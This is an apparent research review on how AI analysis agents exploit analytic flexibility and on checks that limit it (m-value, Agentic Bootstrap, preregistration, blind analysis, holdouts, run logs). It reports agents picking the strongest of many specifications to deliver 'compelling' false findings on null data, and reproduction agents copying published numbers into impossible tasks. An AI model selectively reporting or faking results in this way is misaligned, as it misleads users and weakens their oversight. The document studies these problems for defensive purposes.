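The human finance study took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work, or about two months per team. *When AI Analysts Disagree* reports that its AI counterpart, in which 150 agents worked through three stages, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The finance teams did more, writing and revising papers on six hypotheses, while the immigration agents only fitted regressions to a cleaned file. But someone fishing for a result cares about the price of one more specification, and at about $17 for 1,000, they will usually run out of defensible analyses before they run out of money.

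Checking a reported result costs more than fishing for one, though it is still cheap. To judge whether a reported immigration result was unusual, Miao and colleagues built a reference pool from 60 agent runs for about $100, sixty times the price of one agent's search. The same pool can be used to check every claim about the same question, which helps much more when many people are making claims than when one customer has one report.

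### An answerer with no preference and one that wants a result

In the model, an AI with no preference is right on average, but its standard error is too small, by a factor of 1.4 if τ equals σ and 3 if τ is 2.8σ. A reader who knew τ could widen the interval to correct for this. In practice, the AI's deviations aren't independent across reports, because a model tends to repeat its analytic choices. Every Claude Opus 4.6 agent measured market efficiency in the same way, so any error from that measure would recur in every report.

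If an AI reports the best of several analyses, widening the interval does not correct for that selection. Suppose τ equals σ and the reader uses the correct standard error of 1.41σ. A single unselected analysis is then significant in the wanted direction 2.5% of the time, which is the intended rate. The best of 10 is significant 14% of the time, and the best of 100 is significant 40% of the time. The percentages are the same if each analysis has its own valid standard error and any two analyses correlate at 0.5.

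*Inference after coding agents* describes a direct test of how hard AI agents search for a finding, using data from an imaginary job-support programme with no effect on any outcome. The data covered 2,000 people and nine outcomes, each measured at 6 and 12 months. The agent was asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged to discuss how exploratory it was. The table gives each result as the number of independent tests that would produce the same false-positive rate.

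| Model (November 2026) | Share of data sets with a significant finding | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |

Testing 18 outcomes can produce a false-positive rate of at most 60%, and only if the outcomes are independent, so the two GPT models presumably also searched through subgroups or regression models. Each of their analyses was sound on its own. When the experimenters reran GPT-6-Luna's code on fresh data that also contained no effect, it gave a significant result only 4.1 to 5.9% of the time. Nearly all of the excess false positives therefore came from choosing which analysis to report. The experimenters also took data from three published economics experiments and either shuffled the treatment or invented one. On these data, GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 99 of 102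 cases.

Selection can also mislead when there is a real effect. In another version, the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on all 99 data sets, but on 12 of them it had picked an outcome that the programme did not affect. When its analyses were applied to new data with the same effect, they were significant 68% of the time.

Agents asked for a compelling finding seem to look for the strongest result. In the same paper, a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank gave GPT-6-Luna the immigration data and asked it to lead with the most compelling finding. It ran one regression for each of the six welfare questions, and all six estimates were negative. It chose unemployment support, noting in its log that this had the clearest negative estimate. The result went against the think tank's cause, since a ten-point higher immigrant share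 was associated with 4.6 points lower support on a 100-point scale (p = 0.012). GPT-6-Luna led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 reruns, and in 11 of 20 runs for a client on the opposite side.

An AI that only holds a belief uses less of the flexibility in the analysis. Miao and colleagues' figures give a τ of about 0.010. If the agents on each side had found the best of 100 independent specifications for their own view, the two groups would have ended up 0.051 apart. The actual gap was 0.020, or about 0.010 for each side, which is what they would get from the best of four independent specifications. Each agent had run 100 specifications, so an instruction to analyse the data rigorously may have held them back, or their specifications may have been very similar.

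A persona's belief seems to influence newer models even less. *Inference after coding agents* repeated the experiment with the same prompts and a corrected version of the data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap appeared again, at 4.5 in units of Z. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, it was 0.4 and 0.2, in the opposite direction to the personas' beliefs, and no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona's belief. This makes it more likely that Alizadeh and colleagues found no effect of belief partly because they used newer models than Miao and colleagues.

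This is not evidence that the newest models are neutral analysts. GPT-6-Luna ignored its persona but still found a "compelling" effect in 97 of 99 data sets that contained none. The wording of the request matters more than the stated belief, and a user who writes "find me the strongest evidence" probably doesn't think they are asking for p-hacking.

### The m-value and the Agentic Bootstrap

A reader who has one report and no log can't tell whether k was 1 or 100. Miao and colleagues designed the m-value, which was 0.08 for the phone-call result, for this situation. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and asks how often new data would give so extreme a result. The m-value holds the data fixed and varies the analysis. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a pool of defensible ones, then

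m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t₀) and P(T ≥ t₀)

If the reported analysis is a random draw from the pool, every m-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so 5% of reports should have an m-value below 0.05. A larger share means that the reported analyses are not typical of the pool.

The hard part is getting the pool, because people rarely record what they tried and dropped. The Agentic Bootstrap is a procedure for building one with AI agents:

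1. A language model reads the question and the data description and writes personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Agents with each persona analyse the data and log every specification. For immigration there were three personas, 20 runs of each and 100 specifications per run.
3. An AI reviewer removes specifications with major errors. For immigration, 4,392 remained.
4. The share of the pool at least as extreme as the reported result, doubled, is the estimated m-value. The middle 95% of the pool serves as an interval for the choice of analysis, much as a confidence interval does for sampling.

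The 4,392 specifications come from only 60 runs, and specifications from the same run resemble one another. Miao and colleagues therefore calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

They then placed 897 specifications by 42 human teams in this pool. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected from random draws. Among the significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Rebuilding the pool with GPT-5.4 changed little, and the two pools gave the same classification at the 0.05 level in 93% of cases.

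Miao and colleagues consider the surplus consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. That reading is doubtful. The organisers collected every model a team submitted, not just one main result, and many teams submitted a dozen. Teams may have discarded models before submitting, and nobody recorded whether they did. But a simpler explanation is that people analyse data in ways that agents seldom do. Miao and colleagues found that a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that never appeared in the agents' pool.

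The m-value is also poor at detecting deliberate selection when results in the pool vary widely. On the immigration data, an AI could report a strongly negative result (Z = −4) or a significantly positive one (Z = 2.5), and neither would have an m-value below 0.05. The think-tank analysis had a Z-score of −2.63. About 12% of the 811 analyses from a new set of runs were at least as negative, which gives an m-value of 0.23. By that standard the result was ordinary, even though the agent had picked it as the strongest of six. A low m-value is a reason to suspect selection, but a high one doesn't rule it out, and neither tests whether the effect is real.

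### Do agents cover a narrower range than people?

If agents explored less than people do, their pool would be too narrow and too many human results would look extreme. *When AI Analysts Disagree* concludes that they do explore less. None of its 150 agents averaged relative changes, the most common method among the human finance teams. But Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that, on the immigration data, Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods and Claude Code exceeded it.

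Part of this disagreement is about how to measure diversity. Claude Code was more diverse by number of specifications, running three times as many as an equal number of human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues also measured the overlap between pairs of specifications, dividing the number of recorded choices that both share by the number that either one uses. The median overlap was about 0.45 for pairs of human specifications and for pairs by Claude Code, but 0.70 for pairs by Codex. On this measure, Claude Code's specifications were about as varied as people's, and Codex's were clearly less varied.

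Agents also vary on different analytic choices than people do. The table gives the percentage of 20 human teams, 20 Claude Code runs (Opus 4.7) and 20 Codex runs (GPT-5.5) that made each choice at least once. The last two rows refer to written plans.

| Choice | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel model for country-years | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| All available countries | 15 | 10 | 5 |
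| Only the 13 countries of the 2014 study | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Change in the flow of immigrants | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Refit the model with each country left out in turn | 0 | 90 | 25 |
| Ordered logit, a model for ranked answers | 0 | 90 | 40 |

The human researchers varied in which countries they studied and how they modeled them. The agents mostly made the same choices for their main analysis but planned more checks on it. Claude Code's usual main model included both the stock and the flow of immigrants, which none of the 342 human specifications did.

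The agents' range also depends on their instructions. Miao and colleagues told theirs to vary seven kinds of choice in every round, so some of the breadth of that pool comes from the experimenters. Balaji and colleagues argue that a list of choices fixed in advance misses those that nobody anticipated and so understates the spread. They point to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, where about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from agents' work did not fit the study's own categories. Their alternative is to extract the choices from each agent's code and group them afterwards.

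So far, agents seem to cover a narrower range than people in the main analysis and a wider range in the checks around it. An estimate of τ from agents of one model is therefore a poor guide to how much human experts would disagree, and is probably too low where the main analysis matters most.

### Which analyses belong in the pool

A pool of analyses can also be too wide. Del Giudice and Gangestad, as summarised by Balaji and colleagues, object that most multiverse analyses include alternatives without any justification for treating them as interchangeable, and warn that an uncurated multiverse can become a "black hole". *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) raises the related worry that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a meaningful effect.

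In the phone-call trial, adding bad specifications to the pool could distort the m-value in either direction. The AI's 10-point survey result was the highest of 24, with an m-value of 0.08. Suppose someone adds 24 specifications that measure tablet-taking by whether patients attended their next appointment, and all give estimates near zero. The m-value falls to 0.04, and the AI's result looks more suspicious. Suppose instead that someone adds six specifications that compare only the patients who answered the phone with everyone in the other group. People who answer calls are probably more conscientious anyway, so all six give more than 10 points. Seven of 30 results are now at least as high as the AI's, so the m-value rises to 0.47 and the AI's result looks typical.

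A reviewer should reject both additions. Miao and colleagues' reviewers could have done so, but they also had to accept any defensible measure. The stock and the flow of immigrants are both defensible, though they arguably suit different questions. If so, some of the 2.8 in the model reflects the looseness of the question. Including that part is fair when the user asked the loose question and left the AI to interpret it, but it exaggerates the room an AI has when its user has already fixed the measure.

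*Inference after coding agents* raises a similar objection to the personas. Adding an extremely anti-immigration persona would shift the pool towards negative estimates, so a negative result that had looked extreme would look normal, even though neither the data nor the reported analysis had changed. If newer models ignore their personas, the pool may instead shrink towards their default analyses, and the same human result could become more extreme with each new model. Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value depends on the agents, personas and prompts used to produce it, and ask anyone who reports one to fix and publish all three.

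## How much of that freedom each restriction removes

A restriction can reduce what an AI gains from choosing its own analysis by narrowing the range of defensible results, limiting the search, or hiding the results of the choices from whoever makes them. Rerunning the code does none of these, although AI has made it the easiest check to do.

### Rerunning the code

In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (June 2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave two AI agents the data and code behind 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication, with titles and authors' names removed. Most of the 221 tasks were to reproduce a published result. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 got 93.4% of the tasks right, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex got 62.1%. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest level of CORE-Bench, an earlier test of the same skill.

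These are success rates on code that works. The researchers had run everything three times and kept only results that came out the same each time, plus ten impossible tasks with missing data or code. Rerunning someone's analysis is becoming routine for tasks selected this way. But a rerun repeats every choice in the code, so all 24 specifications of the phone-call trial would pass this check.

A rerun can also go wrong if the agent knows which number to expect. Without the published paper, both agents reported all ten impossible tasks as impossible. With it, Claude Code did so only 63% of the time and Codex 90%, because they sometimes copied the answer from the paper. Adding an instruction to pick the results closest to the paper's lowered Codex's rate to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's failures to that instruction as well, but its rate was 70% with the instruction and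 63% with the paper alone, so access to the paper seems to have been enough. Someone who asks a second AI to rerun a report should therefore give it the data and code but withhold the reported result.

### Fixing the question, the design and the data

In the phone-call trial, fixing the outcome measure would do more to rule out a high estimate than fixing all the other choices. If the health service tells the AI to measure tablet-taking by pharmacy refills, 12 of the 24 specifications remain, the highest estimate is 4 points, and none is significant. If it instead fixes the exclusions, controls and model but leaves the outcome open, only two specifications remain, but one gives 10 points and the other 4.

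Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, had 146 teams of economists do the same task with real data three times, under increasingly strict instructions. The teams estimated how much eligibility for Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) changed the probability of working full-time. DACA is a 2012 American programme that gave work permits to some undocumented immigrants who had arrived as children.

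In the first round, the teams had almost complete freedom. In the second, the organisers defined the eligible and comparison groups exactly and asked how the difference between them had changed after 2012. In the third, the organisers also supplied a cleaned data file and told the teams not to clean it further or drop anyone.

| | Free choice | Groups and design fixed | Data fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
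| Median estimate (percentage points) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Middle half of the estimates | 1.4 to 5.1 | 1.5 to 5.8 | 3.1 to 5.8 |
| Standard deviation of the estimates | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Median standard error | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Middle half of the sample sizes | 61,600 to 356,787 | 18,981 to 48,125 | 17,379 to 17,382 |
| Significant results | 78% | 60% | 64% |

The interquartile range of the estimates was 3.7 points in the first round, 4.3 in the second and 2.7 in the third. The article's headline figures, which give more weight to estimates with small standard errors, are 3.1, 4.0 and 2.4. The drop from the first round to the third was not statistically significant, and the standard deviation did not fall because of a few extreme estimates. Even with the same cleaned file, one team reported that eligibility lowered full-time work by 81 points, and another reported an increase of 65.

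The second round was disappointing because many teams did not apply the definition they had been given. Four teams coded non-veterans as eligible instead of veterans, probably because they misread a variable in which 1 means "not a veteran". Nine did not exclude citizens. Others used "16 or younger" instead of "under 16". According to the article, 20 to 25% of researchers matched the definition exactly, although its breakdown by field adds up to 47 of 145, or about a third. Those who matched it tended to get the larger estimates that most teams found in the third round.

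A written instruction can also have gaps that nobody notices until someone tries to follow it. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents the model specification of the 2014 immigration study, Claude Code got the exact odds ratio for only 17% of the coefficients and Codex for 58%, although both got the sign and significance right for more than 91%. AI may still follow instructions more closely than the economists did, since agents given one red-card team's documented procedure stayed near that team's estimate.

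The spread between the economists' results, converted to a standard deviation, was 2.7 points in the first round and 2.0 in the third. Under the model of the best of k analyses, reporting the highest of ten would add about 4.2 points in the first round and 3.1 in the third. Fixing the groups, the design and the data therefore removed about a quarter of that gain.

The chance of a false positive falls further. If there were no effect, the best of ten analyses would be significant and positive about 95% of the time in the first round and 40% in the third. Most of that fall happens because the standard errors more than doubled as the samples shrank. With the original standard errors, the third-round figure would still be about 90%.

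The teams could still choose their control variables. Across the three rounds, they used 333 different sets in 435 analyses. They also varied in how they entered each control and how they calculated standard errors.

The median estimate rose from 3 points to 5, most of it when the organisers supplied the file. Whoever prepares the data can move the answer for everyone who uses them. The organisers had no stake in it, but a client who hands an AI a cleaned file may have one. (The comparison between the first two rounds has a flaw, because the first set of instructions omitted the requirement that eligible people had finished high school or served in the military.)

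### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Preregistration is meant to limit choices made after seeing the results. A Registered Report goes further, because the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

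Restrictions on analysis should not be credited with the whole gap of 52 points, because Registered Reports also remove journals' preference for positive results. Scheel and colleagues name reduced publication bias and fewer false positives as plausible causes, but don't separate their effects. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones. If 44% of all psychology studies were positive and journals published them at those rates, 62% of the published studies would be positive. For filtering alone to raise that to 96%, a negative study would have to be about 3% as likely to be published as a positive one.

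Filtering that severe is possible in psychology, where researchers may not even write up a failed study. The two kinds of paper may also test different hypotheses. A researcher who doubts a famous finding has a good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication, and hypotheses that researchers doubt should fail more often. The 52 points are therefore an upper limit on the effect of restricting the analysis.

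Ordinary preregistration doesn't remove journals' preference for positive results, and the gaps between preregistered and other papers are smaller in studies that mix it with Registered Reports. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two of these studies. The first found that 64% of results were positive in preregistered papers, compared with 79% in others, and the second found 48% compared with 66%. In the first study, the median effect was 0.16 in preregistered papers and 0.36 in others.

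It is harder to guarantee that an AI analyst wrote its plan before seeing the data. A human team that plans a trial before recruiting patients can't have seen the results. An AI that already has the data file can explore it in minutes and then write a plan dated before its "official" analysis. To prevent this, the health service would have to withhold the file until it had received the plan. Even that may fail with well-known public data, because the findings may have been in the model's training data, as they evidently were for some agents in the red-card experiment.

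A plan also has to constrain the analysis. In the immigration experiment, every Claude Code run went beyond its own plan, and the human teams ran on average 1.8 times as many models as they had planned. Extra models do no harm if the conclusion rests on the planned ones, but someone other than the analyst has to check that it does.

A plan cannot remove the choices made in writing it. An AI trying to get a positive result can preregister the survey as its outcome, follow the plan exactly, and report 10 points.

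### Blind analysis and fresh data

In a blind analysis, someone alters the data before the analyst sees them. The health service could shuffle the column that shows who got the calls. The AI could still find missing values, choose exclusions and check that its code runs, but any difference between the groups would be due to chance. Once the AI had submitted its final code, the health service would run it with the real column restored.

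This prevents the AI from choosing an analysis by its result, but the AI can still choose by the result it expects. It can guess, without seeing the data, that patients will give the caller the answer the caller hopes for.

Fresh data let the analyst explore freely and then test the chosen analysis on cases that didn't influence the choice. The simplest version is a holdout, data the analyst sets aside at the start. In the phone-call trial, the AI could search the records of 300 patients and test its best finding on the other 300. If there were no real effect anywhere, the holdout test would give a false positive 5% of the time, however long the AI had searched. *Inference after coding agents* found roughly this rate when its experimenters reran GPT-6-Luna's code on new data.

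Testing on half the patients raises the standard error from 4 points to 5.7. If the calls really raised tablet-taking by 10 points, this test would detect the effect about 42% of the time, compared with 70% for a test on all 600.

A holdout also works only once. If a finding fails on it and the AI adjusts the analysis and tests again, the AI is searching the holdout as well. If it tries 20 unrelated ideas this way, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and none is real, at least one will pass 64% of the time. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* cites 2015 theoretical work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showing that repeated use of the same data can mislead an analyst even when no single step looks wrong.

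Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy, the reusable holdout. The analyst never sees the holdout and can only put questions to a program that does:

1. The analyst finds something in the exploration data, say a 12-point effect among women over 70, and submits it.
2. The program computes the same effect in the holdout and compares the two, with a little random noise in the comparison.
3. If they roughly agree, the program returns 12, the number the analyst already had.
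4. If they disagree, it returns the holdout's number with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of such corrections.
5. When the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

Each answer reveals so little about the holdout that the analyst can't tailor an analysis to its quirks. This would suit an AI that tests hundreds of ideas, but the noise has to be large enough to hide the influence of single patients, so the method needs far more data than a trial of 600 patients provides.

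Neither kind of holdout prevents a misleading choice between outcomes when the effects on them really differ. Suppose the calls raise the share of patients who say they take their tablets by 8 points and the share who refill their prescriptions by 2. An AI looking for a positive result picks the survey. The health service then runs a new trial with 6,000 patients, and the survey again shows about 8 points, now with a standard error of 1.3. The new data confirm the finding even though the choice of survey was misleading.

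*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) reanalysed many finance papers and found that the choice with the largest effect on a paper's result was most often how the outcome was defined.

When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data, the gap between agents with opposite beliefs shrank to two fifths of its original size. If noise contributes as much to the gap in the real data, fresh data would remove roughly two fifths of it. The rest would remain because it comes from measures that really do point in different directions.

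Fresh data would also be hard to get there. Setting aside half the respondents would leave the same chance differences between countries in both halves, so a proper holdout would have to set aside whole countries, and there are only 31.

### A log of every run

A log lets a reader correct for a search, though it doesn't prevent one. If the log shows that the AI ran all 24 specifications, the reader can divide the 0.05 threshold by 24 and require a p-value below about 0.002, which the reported 0.013 doesn't meet. This correction is too strict when the analyses overlap as much as these do, and like fresh data, it corrects only for noise.

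The final script and report are a poor substitute for a log. Balaji and colleagues (September 2026) used their ForkSCOPE tool to examine 204 red-card analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 by human teams. The tool uses language models to assign every line of a script either to an analytic decision or to routine work such as loading files, then looks for the sentence in the report that describes each decision. It found nearly 4,000 decisions, of which between 7 and 9% appeared in the code but not in the report.

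Someone who has only the report misses much more. From the text alone, the tool recovered about 64% of the code's decisions for the AI analyses and 53% for the human ones. When a report mentioned a decision, the description matched the code 92% of the time for AI and 85% for people. The AI reports were more complete and accurate, though the comparison is rough with 19 human teams. The share of unreported decisions is also uncertain. It roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues had a different Claude model do the reading, and they don't know which reading is more accurate.

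The unreported decisions can be important. Among the choices in the AI analyses, the method for calculating standard errors was the strongest predictor of the verdict and accounted for nearly a quarter of the variation that all the choices together explained. A methods section may not report this choice, and readers could easily overlook it if it does.

Balaji and colleagues also found searches for specifications that took place outside the delivered code. A log has to cover those too, so the platform must record it, not the agent. Even a complete log covers only one session, so a user can still hide the search by running ten sessions and forwarding the log of the best one, unless the platform's operator lists all ten.

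Few customers would make the effort to read logs, but AI can do part of the work. ForkSCOPE's map of the 223 analyses cost $804, about $3.60 for each. The map shows where the analyses differed, which reviewers of single reports cannot do. Reviewers in the immigration experiment passed most reports from both sides. By design, the map does not show which option raises or lowers the result, so a user can't use it to pick the analysis that gives the answer they want.

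### Other analysts, or a person who chooses

Using independent analysts removes the dependence on one analyst's habits, but hiring them is expensive. Huntington-Klein and Portner offered $2,000 to each person who finished, up to about $290,000 in total, and half of the eligible economists who signed up still dropped out, nearly all of them before finishing the first round. Aczel and colleagues paid their reanalysts $100 each, and at that rate five opinions on a single report would cost $500. Gao and Xiao's agents mapped a whole paper's alternatives for less than $100.

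AI analysts are less independent of one another than human analysts are. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* warns that language models may favour the same conventions, overlook what a specialist would know, and share blind spots from their training data. Runs of one model have this problem, and adding another company's model may not solve it. When Claude Code and Codex combined the six welfare questions into one scale, their estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that both built the scale from a more uniform set of questions, while the human teams followed various theories. A group that included both people and models would at least have different habits.

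Alternatively, a person can make the choices and the AI can carry them out. The health service's statistician might write "refills, everyone, adjusted for age and past tablet-taking, by clinic", which takes a few minutes and leaves one of the 24 specifications. This works because the person chooses before any estimate exists, as the agent that rated options in Gao and Xiao's procedure did.

When data involve more forks, people need help seeing their options. In the red-card analyses, Balaji and colleagues counted 317 forks, of which 17 were both common and contested. Their tool lets a user pick an option at each contested fork and checks that the choices are compatible. They have not yet tested it with users.

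A person making the choice also has preferences. The manager who paid for the phone calls might pick the survey as readily as an AI trying to please the manager. Someone who knows the subject and has no stake in the answer has to choose, and such people are scarcer than computing time.

| Restriction | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | copying errors and invented numbers | every analytic choice |
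| Fixing the outcome and the estimand | the choice of a favourable measure | data preparation, controls, model, standard errors |
| Fixing the design and the data as well | about a quarter of the spread among 146 teams of economists, a drop that was not statistically significant | controls and standard errors, and the choices of whoever prepared the data |
| Preregistration | choices made after seeing the results, if the plan is specific and someone checks it | choices made in the plan |
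| Registered Report | the same, and journals' preference for positive results | choices made in the plan, though reviewers can object to them |
| Blind analysis | choosing an analysis by its result | choosing an analysis by the result it will probably give |
| Holdout or new data | the gain from fitting noise | the gain from a measure that really favours one answer |
| Log of every run | secrecy about how many analyses the AI tried | sessions nobody discloses, and choices that needed no search |
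| More runs of the same model | random differences between runs | the model's habits |
| Models from several companies | some of each model's habits | blind spots that the models share |
| Independent human analysts | dependence on one analyst's habits | disagreement over a vague question, at $100 or more per analyst |
| A person without a stake chooses before any results | the AI's choice of analysis | that person's judgement, and details too small to specify |
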